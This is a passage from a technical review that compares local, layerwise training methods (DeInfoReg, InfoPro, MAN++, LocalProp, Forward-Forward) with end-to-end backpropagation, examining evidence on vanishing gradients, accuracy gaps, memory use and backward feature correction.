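Each module's loss includes its classifier's cross-entropy, with a weight of only 0.001. According to Huang, Lin and Chen, this term updates the projector and the classifier, while the encoder learns from the other three terms. In their text experiments the projector does nothing, so the cross-entropy trains only the classifier.

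### Stacks of up to 14 modules

To test whether short gradient paths prevent vanishing gradients, Huang, Lin and Chen trained stacked LSTMs on AGNews with 4 to 14 modules. They report the mean test accuracy and its standard deviation:

| Modules | Backpropagation | DeInfoReg |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 91.08 ± 0.21% | 92.03 ± 0.18% |
| 6 | 91.55 ± 0.07% | 92.20 ± 0.07% |
| 8 | 91.41 ± 0.30% | 92.11 ± 0.06% |
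| 10 | 50.78 ± 0.16% | 92.10 ± 0.16% |
| 12 | 45.14 ± 0.23% | 92.28 ± 0.28% |
| 14 | 25.00 ± 0.24% | 92.12 ± 0.29% |

Guessing among four topics gives 25% accuracy, so the deepest network trained by backpropagation had learned nothing useful. The small standard deviations suggest that unlucky starting weights did not cause the failure.

Huang, Lin and Chen also plotted the average size of the gradient in each module of the 10-module network. Under backpropagation it approached zero in the modules near the input, while under DeInfoReg it stayed much larger there.

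### Did the shorter paths cause the difference?

The plot shows the gradients of the encoders but not the projectors. Huang, Lin and Chen say this "isolates the effect of our method on the gradient flow". They conclude that the larger gradients come from relieving the vanishing gradient problem, not from extra supervision or a larger loss weight.

The two sets of gradients come from different losses, so they are not comparable even when the projectors are left out. Backpropagation's gradients are derivatives of the cross-entropy at the output, while DeInfoReg's come from the variance, invariance and covariance losses of each module. Since the size of a gradient depends on the scale of its loss, the raw values cannot show how much signal each method delivers.

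Dividing by the last module's gradient would not help, because each DeInfoReg module has its own loss. A large gradient in the first module means only that this module's loss has not yet been minimized. The later modules could not have shrunk this gradient, because it never passed through them. The plot therefore confirms that the cuts work as intended, but it does not show whether they are the reason for the better accuracy.

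It is also unclear whether the plot shows the error signal or the weight gradients, which can shrink at different rates. The caption refers to the encoder's output, which would mean the error signal, but the text refers to gradients "in the encoders", which could mean the weight gradients.

The tiny gradients may partly result from the failure. In post-norm transformers, the most extreme vanishing occurred in models that had already collapsed. Backpropagation trained the 8-module network well, so if a plot of its gradients showed that they were also very small in the first modules, small gradients alone could not explain the failure at 10 modules.

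Other results in the same paper show how much the choice of loss matters. On IMDB, an LSTM trained with all three local terms reached 90.36%, and one with only the invariance loss reached 89.90%. Without the invariance loss, accuracy was between 83.4% and 84.0%, about four points below backpropagation, although the gradient paths were just as short. With a VGG network on CIFAR-100, changing nothing but the weight of the cross-entropy moved accuracy between 47.91% and 73.28%. (Small differences in these tests mean little, since two of them give 74.27% and 72.66% for what appear to be the same settings.)

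### LSTMs protect the signal across time, not between layers

LSTM stands for long short-term memory, a design that Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997 to keep gradients from vanishing over long sequences. Each unit has a cell value $c_t$, which it carries from one time step to the next:

$$c_t = f_t\, c_{t-1} + i_t\, u_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \tanh(c_t).$$

Here $u_t$ is a new value computed from the input, and $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ are gates between 0 and 1. If $f_t$ is close to 1, the error signal travels back along the cell from step to step almost unchanged.

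In a stack of LSTMs, each layer receives the outputs $h_t$ of the layer below, and no cell connects one layer to the next. To go down one layer at the same time step, the error signal passes through the output gate, the slope of a tanh, the input gate, the slope of another tanh and a weight matrix. With both gates half open and both slopes at their maximum of 1, this route multiplies the signal by $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$ times the weights. Routes through the gates and through later time steps add to the signal, but none of them passes it down unchanged.

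*Deep Independently Recurrent Neural Network (IndRNN)* (2019) likewise attributes the decay in deep LSTMs to the gates and tanh functions. *Gating Revisited* (2019) points out that many earlier analyses of recurrent networks covered only the time dimension.

Engineers had run into this limit long before DeInfoReg. According to *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), plain stacks of LSTMs worked well with up to four layers, barely with six and very poorly beyond eight. Adding skip connections between the layers let Google train much deeper stacks, and it used eight layers in most of its experiments.

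Huang, Lin and Chen describe no skip connections between the layers of their LSTM, and they leave combining DeInfoReg with residual connections to future work. They object that residual networks still contain long gradient paths. But in trained residual networks, most of the gradient came through the short paths.

The depth of their networks is also uncertain. According to the description of the general setup, each module has four layers of bidirectional LSTM, which read the text in both directions, but the depth experiment treats 10 modules as 10 layers. If each module had one layer, backpropagation failed somewhere between 8 and 10 layers, roughly where Google's plain stacks did. If each had four, backpropagation successfully trained a plain stack of 32 layers, which seems unlikely given Google's experience.

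### What the collapse in accuracy does show

Unlike gradient norms, test accuracy can be compared between methods that use different losses, so the drop to 25% is good evidence that end-to-end training failed in this deep stack while local training did not. Limited capacity cannot be the reason, because nearly the same layers classified 92% of the items correctly when trained with DeInfoReg. Overfitting is also unlikely, since an overfitted network usually does far better than guessing on a task like this. The remaining explanation is that optimization failed, and vanishing gradients are a plausible cause because the stack has no direct route between layers.

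It is less clear that DeInfoReg made good use of the depth. Its accuracy was 92.03% with 4 modules and 92.12% with 14, a difference well within the variation between runs. Every module trains on the labels, so the first few may have solved the task and the rest may only have preserved their result. Each module has its own classifier, so measuring the accuracy of every classifier in the 14-module network would show whether this happened. If the first few already reached 92%, the experiment would show only that ten extra modules do no harm under local training, not that local training can make a deep network better than a shallow one.

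### Networks that backpropagation trains well

Huang, Lin and Chen also tested shallower LSTMs, a transformer, VGG and ResNet-18, a residual network. The table gives the models' test accuracies at a batch size of 256, the largest they used for all four. DBpedia is a text classification task, and TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs, which they shrank to 32 by 32 pixels.

| Network | Data set | Backpropagation | DeInfoReg | Difference |
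|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | IMDB | 87.82% | 90.10% | +2.28 |
| LSTM | AGNews | 91.47% | 92.22% | +0.75 |
| LSTM | DBpedia | 98.48% | 98.62% | +0.14 |
| Transformer | IMDB | 87.50% | 88.86% | +1.36 |
| Transformer | AGNews | 90.74% | 91.90% | +1.16 |
| Transformer | DBpedia | 97.59% | 97.85% | +0.26 |
| VGG | CIFAR-10 | 93.63% | 93.22% | −0.41 |
| VGG | CIFAR-100 | 71.02% | 74.03% | +3.01 |
| VGG | TinyImageNet | 43.70% | 51.48% | +7.78 |
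| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10 | 93.48% | 92.01% | −1.47 |
| ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 | 71.00% | 71.44% | +0.44 |
| ResNet-18 | TinyImageNet | 47.73% | 48.49% | +0.76 |

Backpropagation does not collapse in any of these cases. DeInfoReg does somewhat better than backpropagation on text, worse on CIFAR-10, and better on the two harder image sets. The paper's figures for Associated Learning are less reliable, because the CIFAR-100 results for that method are identical for VGG and ResNet-18 at every batch size, which looks like a copying error.

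The transformer has 12 layers and normalizes after each skip connection (post-norm). By the earlier estimate, its skip path alone would keep about 1/4,000 of the signal at the start of training. Backpropagation still came within about 1.4 points of DeInfoReg on every text task, so damping on this scale is not enough to ruin training.

VGG, which has no skip connections, shows the largest gain, on TinyImageNet, while ResNet-18, which has them, gains much less. Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern with SCPL, which matched or beat backpropagation on VGG but lost to it on ResNet. They suggest that skip connections already provide what the local losses would add. However, this VGG has only nine convolutional layers, uses batch normalization and reaches 93.6% on CIFAR-10 with backpropagation. Its early layers evidently receive a usable gradient on CIFAR-10, and the gradient path is just as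 long on TinyImageNet.

Regularization could explain the gain at least as well. Huang, Lin and Chen replaced some training labels on IMDB with wrong ones. DeInfoReg's lead over backpropagation grew from 1.9 points with clean labels to 5.2 points at 40% noise. At 80% noise the lead was about 10 points, though with a standard deviation of 8. Stronger gradients would not obviously make a network more robust to wrong labels, but a constraint on the hidden features might well help keep it from fitting them.

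The practical gains were modest. With VGG on CIFAR-100, DeInfoReg on four processors was 1.41 to 1.47 times as fast as backpropagation on one processor, but on a single processor it was slower. With an LSTM, it used practically the same amount of memory as backpropagation.

### An experiment that would separate the causes

DeInfoReg differs from backpropagation in the kind of loss, the number of losses and the cuts between modules. Three further versions of the 14-module LSTM would separate these changes from one another, and from the missing skip connections:

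| Version | What it would mean if this version reached about 92% |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy at the output, with skip connections between layers | A direct path from the final loss is enough, and local losses are unnecessary |
| DeInfoReg's loss at the last module only, without cuts | The kind of loss prevents the collapse, even over the full-length path |
| DeInfoReg's losses at every module, without cuts | The added losses prevent the collapse, and blocking the long paths is unnecessary |

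The result with skip connections is hard to predict. Google's experience suggests they would fix the deep stack, and Li, Liu and Gong (2018), in *Layer Trajectory LSTM*, say they partly solve the problem. But *Deep Independently Recurrent Neural Network (IndRNN)* reports that they do not significantly improve deep LSTMs, because the signal still decays inside each residual block. *Gating Revisited* also describes the gains as limited.

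The version with every loss and no cuts would also allow a fair measurement of gradient size. The first module's gradient would be the sum of 14 parts, one from each module's loss, and one could compute each part separately. All the losses have the same form, so a steady decline in the size of these parts from the nearest loss to the farthest would show how much the gradient shrinks as it passes back through the stack. The measurements should start with the first few updates, before any collapse can affect them.

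One could then vary the length of the paths while keeping every loss and head the same. Each loss would train its own module and the $s$ modules below it, with $s = 0$ for DeInfoReg and $s = 13$ for no cuts. If shorter paths help, accuracy should fall as $s$ grows. In *LocalProp* (2026), strictly local training produced useful features in early blocks but then levelled off, while full backpropagation continued to improve with depth. This finding suggests that longer paths help, and it prompted experiments with longer gradient spans in the same paper.

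## How locally trained networks compare with end-to-end training

In 2006, Hinton, Osindero and Teh, and then Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues, trained deep networks one layer at a time. Each layer learned, without labels, to represent the output of the layer below. This gave the early layers a useful start that did not depend on a signal from the network's output. Both groups then fine-tuned the whole network, Bengio's group with backpropagation and Hinton's with a different algorithm. Most researchers dropped layerwise training once better initial weights, ReLU and normalization allowed them to train deep networks directly. In *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (2019), Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon skipped the fine-tuning phase. Their 11-layer network came close to the accuracy of end-to-end backpropagation, but only when the heads had several layers. A year later, in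 *Decoupled Greedy Learning of CNNs* (DGL), they trained all the blocks at the same time.

DeInfoReg succeeded on deep LSTM stacks that backpropagation could not train. Most newer comparisons use networks that backpropagation can train, so they test whether local losses produce a better network even when gradients from the final loss can reach the early layers.

### Image networks with few and many cuts

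A block that trains on its own loss gets no information about how the next block will use its output. *MAN++* supplies some of this information by including a copy of the next block's first layer in each block's head. The copy's weights follow a running average of the real layer's weights, plus a small learned correction. Gradients still stop at the block boundaries, but each block trains through a layer similar to the one that receives its output.

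The developers added these copied layers to DGL and to InfoPro, a local method that also trains each block to keep enough information to reconstruct the input image. The table gives test errors on CIFAR-10 and validation errors on ImageNet. The local method is InfoPro for the two ImageNet ResNets and DGL for the other networks.

| Data set | Network | Blocks | Layers per block | Local method alone | With copied layers | End-to-end |
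|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | 8 | 4 | 11.63% | 8.06% | 6.37% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-32 | 16 | 2 | 14.08% | 8.75% | 6.37% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-110 | 55 | 2 | 14.45% | 9.51% | 5.42% |
| ImageNet | VGG-13 | 10 | 1 or 2 | 35.60% | 30.93% | 28.41% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 4 | about 25 | 22.81% | 21.66% | 22.03% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 4 | 38 | 22.93% | 21.28% | 21.60% |

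Local training is clearly worse than end-to-end training when blocks have one or two layers, and the copied layers make up only part of the difference. It is slightly better when blocks have 25 or more layers, but gradient paths within those blocks are still long, so local training does best where it shortens the paths least. The ResNets also have skip connections, which already give gradients short paths to the early layers during backpropagation.

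In the 16-block ResNet-32, the running average alone lowered the error from 14.08% to 11.07%, and the learned correction and its scaling lowered it further to 8.75%. The developers did not test an equally large head with ordinary trained weights, so some of the gain may come from the larger head, since larger heads had also helped SCPL. For ResNet-101, the complete method cut peak memory from 19.7 to 10.9 GB per processor, but on a single processor each pass through ImageNet took 22% longer.

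*LocalProp* treats each of a vision transformer's 12 layers as a separate block and trains one layer at a time. Each layer first learns to predict the representations of hidden parts of an image, then learns to classify images through its own linear classifier. On CIFAR-10, the network reached 76.69% accuracy, compared with 87.29% for full backpropagation. Linear classifiers fitted to each layer's output showed that the gap came from the later layers, which added little accuracy under local training.

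Training four neighboring layers together raised accuracy to 86.22%, closing 90% of the gap. Peak memory was 1.46 GiB, compared with 0.69 GiB for one layer and 3.48 GiB for all twelve. Longer gradient paths produced a better network here. Training each layer to match the output of the next or the last layer, without passing gradients between layers, added only about half a percentage point.

The gap was much larger on ImageNet, where the transformer reached 37.12% accuracy with local training and 76.87% with full backpropagation. DGL did no better on the same transformer, at 36.88%. With ResNet-50 divided into 14 groups of layers, the ImageNet accuracies were 55.75% for *LocalProp*, 57.14% for DGL and 76.13% for backpropagation.

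### Wider layers

A wide layer has room for information that its own loss does not require but later layers could use. In *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-Wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation*, Mansur and Zylberberg (2026) tested whether width can make up for the missing gradient from later layers. They trained four-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 without labels. Their main loss, Barlow Twins, makes the representations of two distorted versions of an image agree and penalizes redundancy between the entries of the representations.

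In the greedy version, the first layer trained for 250 passes through the data and was then frozen, the second layer trained on its output, and so on. In the end-to-end version, all four layers trained together for 1,000 passes. A vote among the 200 training images with the most similar representations then determined each test image's class. The base network has 32, 64, 128 and 256 channels in its four layers, and the other networks use multiples of these numbers. The weight counts in the table follow from the channel numbers.

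| Width | Weights in the four layers | End-to-end accuracy | Greedy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.4 million | 67.69% | 63.60% |
| 4× | 6 million | 75.85% | 71.98% |
| 8× | 25 million | 77.32% | 75.37% |
| 16× | 99 million | 77.83% | 77.03% |
| 32× | 396 million | 75.39% | 78.29% |

Greedy training overtakes end-to-end training at the largest width, partly because the end-to-end result gets worse. In one run at this width, end-to-end accuracy peaked at 77.43% after 260 passes and then declined. Gradually lowering the learning rate brought the final accuracy to 77.08%, which reduced the greedy network's lead from 2.9 to 1.2 points.

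The widest end-to-end network reached a lower training loss than the greedy one, so optimization had not failed. The Barlow Twins loss does not use class labels, however, and lowering it beyond a certain point seems to make the features less useful for classification. Greedy training may have benefited from minimizing the loss less thoroughly.

Making the layers of an eight-layer network 16 times wider raised accuracy by 12.01 points with greedy training but by only 0.07 points with end-to-end training. The final accuracies were then close, though backpropagation still reached a higher peak accuracy during training. With SimCLR, another loss that needs no labels, backpropagation was still slightly more accurate in the four-layer network even at 32 times the base width.

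Extra width is also an inefficient way to replace the end-to-end gradient. The greedy network needed 396 million weights to do one point better than an end-to-end network with 25 million. These networks are too shallow to provide much evidence about vanishing gradients.

### Language models in two and four blocks

Moon and colleagues provide the most detailed comparison for language models. They trained Llama-style transformers with 125 million parameters (12 layers) and 400 million parameters (24 layers), either whole or divided into two or four equal blocks. All models of the same size used the same settings and amount of text, about 2.7 billion tokens for the smaller size and 7.5 billion for the larger.

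End-to-end training reached a validation loss of 2.771 nats per token with the smaller model and 2.418 with the larger. (A nat is the unit of cross-entropy computed with natural logarithms.) The table shows how much higher the final-output loss was with local training.

| Head on each block before the last | 125M, 2 blocks | 125M, 4 blocks | 400M, 2 blocks | 400M, 4 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
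| Small feed-forward network | +0.046 | +0.132 | +0.041 | +0.112 |
| The same with a transformer layer in front | +0.028 | +0.078 | +0.032 | +0.075 |
| The same, and the first block also predicts the token after next | +0.017 | +0.074 | +0.027 | +0.062 |

Local training gave a higher loss than end-to-end training in every case, and the gap more than doubled from two blocks to four. With four blocks, the gap was smaller in the larger model, but with two blocks, it was slightly larger in that model for two of the three heads. A loss increase of 0.132 nats means 14% higher perplexity, and 0.027 nats means about 3%.

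Block length alone does not explain these gaps. The smaller model split into two blocks and the larger model split into four both have six layers per block, so their gradient paths are equally long. With the simplest heads, however, the gap is 0.046 for the smaller model and 0.112 for the larger one. The number of boundaries between blocks therefore seems to matter too, although the models also differ in size.

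Adding a transformer layer to the heads closed 22 to 41% of the gap. Predicting two tokens ahead helped at the first boundary, but four-block models that used this target at every boundary did worse than those that predicted only the next token. Moon and colleagues also tried a contrastive loss, which trained the first block to recognize its own later activations among alternatives. The block solved this task by encoding token positions, and the loss at the final output stalled at about 7.3.

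In the four-block models, the losses of successive blocks followed nearly the same curve. The first block of the smaller model, with only three layers and its head, predicted the next token almost as well as the full stack. Better heads lowered all four curves but left them close together. Later modules may also have added little in DeInfoReg, whose accuracy hardly changed between 4 and 14 modules.

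Moon and colleagues used one random seed for each setting. Two runs that differed only in random variation had losses about 0.003 nats apart. Most of the gaps are much larger than that, but the difference of 0.004 between the two better heads in the smaller four-block model could be noise.

Local training also used more computation than end-to-end training on the same amount of text. With four blocks, the heads add 57 to 97% to the training computation of the smaller model and 27 to 48% to that of the larger one, mostly because every head scores all 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. If the end-to-end models had been trained on enough extra text to match this computation, the gap would probably have been larger. However, dividing the larger model into four blocks roughly halved the peak memory per processor, from 29.2 GiB to between 14.5 and 15.8 GiB.

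Laskin, Metz and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern in much smaller models. As Moon and colleagues report, a transformer with 6 million parameters reached a loss of 3.62 with backpropagation, 3.73 when trained in two blocks and 3.76 with one layer per block. Blocks that overlapped by one layer reached 3.66, so letting some gradient cross the boundaries closed much of the gap with backpropagation.

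### Forward-Forward on real images

Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm (2022) trains each layer on a score computed from its own activations. The original version teaches a layer to produce large activations for real examples and small ones for false examples. *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (Chen, 2026) develops a stronger version for image networks. This version uses a fixed random matrix to turn each convolutional layer's squared activations into class scores, then trains the layer on those scores. No gradient passes between convolutional layers.

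Chen compared Forward-Forward with deep supervision in a VGG network with seven convolutional layers. Deep supervision reached 93.73% on CIFAR-10, against 91.33% for Forward-Forward, and 73.21% on CIFAR-100, against 67.28%. A second random seed gave nearly the same differences. The two methods also use different local losses and heads, so the gradient cuts may not account for the whole gap. Each accuracy is the network's best on the test images during training, so these figures are somewhat optimistic.

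Backpropagation from a single loss reached an even higher accuracy on CIFAR-10, 94.80%. The local losses therefore did not help this network, even when nothing blocked the gradients.

The later Forward-Forward layers added little, as in *LocalProp*. Class scores from the first layer alone were right for 43.5% of the CIFAR-10 test images. Accuracy rose to 91.2% at the fifth layer and then stayed level, with 91.0% at the seventh.

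Local training compared more favorably on artificial tasks. Chen used a small random network to label artificial inputs and trained other networks to reproduce the labels. Forward-Forward was 0.23 points behind deep supervision with 5 classes but 2 points ahead with 50. On photographs, it fell further behind with more classes, from 2.4 points on the 10 classes of CIFAR-10 to 5.9 on the 100 of CIFAR-100. These data sets also contain different images, so Chen trained networks on the CIFAR-100 images with either 20 broad or 100 fine categories. After 50 passes through the data, Forward-Forward was 8.0 points behind with the broad categories and 11.4 with the fine ones. This suggests that fine distinctions are harder for local training, but both networks were still improving.

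On a subset of ImageNet with 100 classes, Forward-Forward reached only 49.4% accuracy. Chen interprets this as a limit that was not visible on small images, but cites a concurrent Forward-Forward method that reached 73.0% with a different VGG network. The limit may therefore be specific to this version of the algorithm.

### Does local training save memory?

Backpropagation has to keep the activations of every layer for the backward pass, while layer-by-layer training can discard them as it goes. Chen measured how much memory this saves on a VGG network with eight convolutional layers, using batches of 128 larger images and a laptop graphics processor with 8 GB of memory.

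| Training method | Peak memory | Images per second |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, full batch | 8.18 GB | 14 |
| Backpropagation, two half-batches per update | 4.18 GB | 157 |
| Backpropagation, recomputing some activations | 6.35 GB | 92 |
| Forward-Forward, full batch | 7.90 GB | 138 |

Plain backpropagation exceeded the processor's memory and slowed sharply. Splitting each batch in half and adding the two gradients before the update fixed this. This version was faster than Forward-Forward and used about half the memory.

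Smaller batches would probably reduce Forward-Forward's memory use too, so the table somewhat favors backpropagation. But even with equal batch sizes on small images, where both methods fit into memory, Forward-Forward used only 3.4% less memory. The savings in *MAN++* and in the language models were much larger. The difference may depend on how evenly a network's activations are spread over its layers, because a single very large layer determines peak memory use however the network is divided.

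### Local training ahead in a spiking network

*Toward On-Chip Training of Spiking Neural Networks for Dense Event-Based Vision* (Vaillant, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) reports a growing advantage for local training over end-to-end training. The task was to estimate optical flow, the apparent motion at every point of an image, from cameras that record changes in brightness. The units of a spiking network communicate through brief on-off pulses. Here, an encoder reduces the resolution of the image in several stages and a decoder restores it. Each block has its own learned head, which predicts the flow at a suitable resolution.

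Vaillant and colleagues varied the number of stages. The table gives the average distance in pixels between the predicted and true motion on the validation data.

| Depth setting | Parameters | End-to-end error | Local error | Local lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.8 million | 1.377 | 1.366 | 0.011 |
| 4 | 2.3 million | 1.250 | 1.197 | 0.053 |
| 5 | 8.7 million | 1.424 | 1.165 | 0.259 |

At the largest depth, the end-to-end network got worse while the locally trained one continued to improve. Vaillant and colleagues attribute this to less overfitting in the locally trained network. The official test data support this explanation at the middle depth, where the end-to-end error rose by 55% from validation to test, to 1.941 pixels, and the local error rose by 40%, to 1.670 pixels.

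Each added stage also doubles the largest layer width, and the parameter count grows about elevenfold from the smallest network to the largest, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of depth. Vaillant and colleagues do not report training errors. A high training error in the deepest end-to-end network would point to an optimization problem, as it did in the plain networks that led to ResNet.

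Vanishing gradients near the input are a less likely cause, because the network links each encoder stage directly to the decoder stage of the same resolution. These links give the first layers a short path to the final loss however deep the network is. Other optimization problems remain possible, since spiking units have no usable derivative and training has to substitute an artificial one.

Local training did worse than end-to-end training, however, at labeling each pixel by object type. The overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes, was 44.7% with local training and 48.4% with end-to-end training on one data set, and 38.3% and 39.0% on another. Local training also depended on the heads. In the flow task, simplifying the heads of the encoder and the middle block and freezing them at random values raised the local error from 1.197 to 4.923 pixels.

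### Weak baselines and missing gradient measurements

Some apparent successes of local training depend on a weak end-to-end baseline. *MAN++* reports small gains over backpropagation for three sizes of vision transformer on ImageNet. But the end-to-end error rises from 35.6% for the smallest model to 39.2% for the largest, which suggests that the training settings did not suit these models. The baseline error for the middle size is 37.4%, whereas *LocalProp* cites a published result equivalent to 23.1% for a transformer of this size. Small gains over the weaker baseline are therefore little evidence that local training could replace well-tuned end-to-end training.

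*LocalProp* compares its own local runs on ImageNet with a published end-to-end result, so differences in the training procedure may account for some of the 40-point gap. Local training did worse in both the language-model and Forward-Forward comparisons, which are more reliable in this respect because in each, the same researchers trained the local and end-to-end networks with largely the same settings.

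Of these six studies, only *LocalProp* reports measured gradient sizes. Chen derives an upper bound on the gradient of each layer's loss with respect to its squared activations, which does not show how large the gradients were. The other four compare accuracy or loss, so they cannot show whether local training enlarged the gradients in the early layers.

*LocalProp* computed two gradients for each transformer layer, one from its local loss and one from the final classification loss, using the same weights and images. On average over the layers, the local gradient was 1.04 times as long as the end-to-end one, and the two pointed in partly similar directions in every layer. Shortening the paths therefore barely changed the average gradient size in this network, which has skip connections, though the average could hide a larger difference in the first few layers. Local training was still more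 than ten points less accurate than end-to-end training on CIFAR-10.

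## Why a large gradient in the early layers is not enough

In *LocalProp*, the local gradients were about as long as the end-to-end ones, but local training was still less accurate. Very deep plain networks show the same problem from another side. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Local Learning with Successive Gradient Reconciliation*, trained VGG networks of different depths on CIFAR-10 and report these accuracies:

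| Layers | Backpropagation | Local training |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 90.76% | 84.81% |
| 17 | 90.95% | 86.38% |
| 27 | 90.46% | 86.95% |
| 37 | 78.47% | 86.09% |
| 47 | 37.68% | 85.30% |
| 57 | failed | 85.51% |

As with DeInfoReg, local training kept working at depths where backpropagation failed. Yang and colleagues attribute that failure to vanishing or exploding gradients. But none of the locally trained networks matched a 12-layer network trained with backpropagation. Short gradient paths made the deep networks trainable, and something other than vanishing gradients kept their accuracy below 87%.

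### What the later layers' Jacobians carry

The end-to-end error signal after layer $m$, $J_{m+1}^\top \cdots J_L^\top g_L$, depends on how every later layer uses layer $m$'s activations. A local gradient contains the Jacobian of the auxiliary head in place of the later layers' Jacobians, so it depends only on how the head uses those activations.

For example, suppose a network has to predict whether a staircase lamp is on. The lamp has two switches and is on when exactly one of them is up. The network's three inputs are the switch positions $a$ and $b$, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and a light sensor that is right 80% of the time. The first block can pass on only two of these inputs. Its head can add those two with adjustable weights and turn the sum into a probability. The second block can also multiply the two inputs.

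No weighted sum of the two switch positions helps predict whether the lamp is on, so a linear head that receives only those positions does best by always predicting a probability of 50%. This gives a cross-entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$.

| Inputs passed on by the first block | Lowest local loss | Lowest final loss |
|---|---|---|
| The sensor and one switch | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Both switches | 0.69 | 0 |

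Local training therefore keeps the sensor reading and discards the switch's position, which no later layer can recover. The finished network is wrong one time in five, although it had enough capacity for a perfect solution. A larger local gradient would only make the first block converge on the sensor sooner.

With end-to-end training, the second block can compute the product $ab$, whose derivative with respect to $a$ is $b$. The error signal for one switch then depends on the position of the other, so training can push the first block to keep both. A head with a hidden layer could also learn to combine the switches, but it would lengthen the gradient path.

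### Information lost in the first blocks

In *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021) looked for this kind of loss in a 32-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 by fitting a linear classifier to the features of every layer. Local training made the classes much easier to separate after the first block or two, but later blocks added little. With end-to-end training, the features improved steadily and were better than the locally trained ones by the last layers.

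They also trained a new convolutional network to classify images from each layer's features, and a decoder to reconstruct the images. In the end-to-end network, the features stayed equally useful for classification throughout, while the reconstructions gradually got worse. In the locally trained networks, classification accuracy and reconstruction quality both dropped sharply within the first few blocks. These tests measure what a new network can extract, so some of the missing information may still have been present in a form that was hard to use.

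Their remedy, InfoPro, adds a reconstruction loss to each block before the last:

$$E_k = \lambda_1 R_k + \lambda_2 C_k,$$

where $R_k$ is the error in reconstructing the input image from the block's output and $C_k$ is the usual classification loss. Reconstruction alone would let a block copy its input without learning anything about the classes. Tests of the weights on a four-block network favored a small $\lambda_2$ in the first block and a larger one in the third, so early blocks did better under less pressure to classify.

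The table gives test errors for the 32-layer network. DGL uses the same larger classifier heads as InfoPro but no reconstruction loss, so comparing the last two columns shows the effect of adding that loss.

| Blocks | Simple heads | DGL | InfoPro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (end-to-end) | 7.37% | – | – |
| 2 | 10.30% | 8.69% | 8.13% |
| 4 | 16.07% | 11.48% | 8.64% |
| 8 | 21.19% | 14.17% | 11.40% |
| 16 | 24.59% | 16.21% | 14.23% |

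With 16 blocks, replacing the classification loss with a contrastive loss lowered InfoPro's error further, to 12.75%. Extra computation does not explain the gains. Wang and colleagues added layers in a 110-layer network with 16 blocks and simple heads until the computation matched InfoPro's. This lowered the error only from 18.92% to 17.35%, while InfoPro reached 10.78%.

Lost information thus explains part of the gap, but with 16 blocks, even InfoPro's better version had a far higher error than end-to-end training. Reconstruction rewards a block for keeping the background of a photograph as well as the object in it. It gives the block no signal about which details the later layers will use or how to arrange them.

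### Errors that only joint training corrects

An early layer can also keep the right information and mix it with something that belongs elsewhere. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, give the example of a network that has to learn

$$x_1^4 + 2x_2^4 + 0.1\,\big(x_1^4 + 2x_2^4 + x_3^2\big)^2.$$

The lower layers can represent polynomials up to degree 4. Ideally they would learn $x_1^4 + 2x_2^4$, which a higher layer could then use to build the squared term. If they train alone, training also pushes them to fit part of the squared term. They may then learn something like $(x_1^2 + \sqrt{0.1}\,x_3^2)^2 + 2x_2^4$, which mixes $x_3$ into the feature that the higher layer needs.

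When all the layers train together, the higher layer gradually learns the squared term, which removes it from the remaining error. The lower layers can then no longer reduce the error by imitating that term, so their features move back toward $x_1^4 + 2x_2^4$. Allen-Zhu and Li call this backward feature correction.

The correction can work over a short gradient path. In Allen-Zhu and Li's networks, the output is a weighted sum of contributions from all layers, so a lower layer has a direct link to the loss. But the lower layer must share that loss with the higher layers, so that their progress changes its error. Allen-Zhu and Li infer that most of the useful backward signal in a residual network travels along the skip connections. This agrees with the evidence that residual networks train well on short paths from the final loss, and explains why short paths from separate losses can do worse.

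They proved that a variant of gradient descent learns a certain class of functions efficiently in this way. The guarantee has narrow conditions:

- The target is itself a network with quadratic activations and well-conditioned weights, whose layers become rapidly narrower with depth.
- Each layer contributes much less to the target than the one below it.
- The inputs follow a normal distribution or one of certain related distributions.
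- The depth grows more slowly than $\log\log d$ for $d$ inputs, and $\log\log d$ is only about 2.6 for a million inputs.

Allen-Zhu and Li proved that kernel methods and some other learners without a hierarchy of layers cannot learn these functions efficiently. They state, without proof, that they do not believe layer-by-layer training can either. They exclude methods with deep auxiliary heads from this claim because the head can serve as the missing higher layers.

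Their experiments show a similar effect in ordinary networks. They trained only the first layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, for 80 epochs, until its features stopped improving. When they then trained all the layers, the first layer's features improved again. In VGG and residual networks of moderate width, layer-by-layer training stopped improving accuracy after about three layers.

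### Updates that do not suit the next block

Yang and colleagues examined what happens when two blocks train at the same time on separate losses, $E_1$ and $E_2$. Write $\theta_1$ for the first block's weights. The mismatch is the difference between the gradient that would lower the second loss and the gradient that the first block follows:

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\partial E_2}{\partial \theta_1} - \frac{\partial E_1}{\partial \theta_1}.$$

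They proved that after each step,

$$E_2^{\text{new}} - E_2^* \;\le\; (1-\alpha\mu)\,\big(E_2^{\text{old}} - E_2^*\big) + \alpha\,\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2,$$

where $E_2^*$ is the lowest possible loss and $\alpha$ is half the first block's learning rate. The proof requires small enough learning rates, gradients that change smoothly and a loss that is steep wherever it is above its minimum, with $\mu$ measuring the steepness. If the mismatch keeps the same length, the bound levels off at $\lVert\varepsilon\rVert^2/\mu$ above the minimum. With end-to-end training, $\varepsilon$ is zero.

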